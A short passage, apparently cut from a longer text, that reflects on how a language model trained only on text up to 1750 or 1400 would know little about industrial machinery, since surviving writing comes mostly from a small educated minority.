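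All these dates fall after the Industrial Revolution began. A model trained only on text up to 1750 could be asked about steam power, but it would have much less training data. A model with a cutoff of 1400 would have no printed European books, only surviving manuscripts, written mostly by clergy, officials and other members of a small educated minority. The millwrights and miners who knew most about machines left very little writing.
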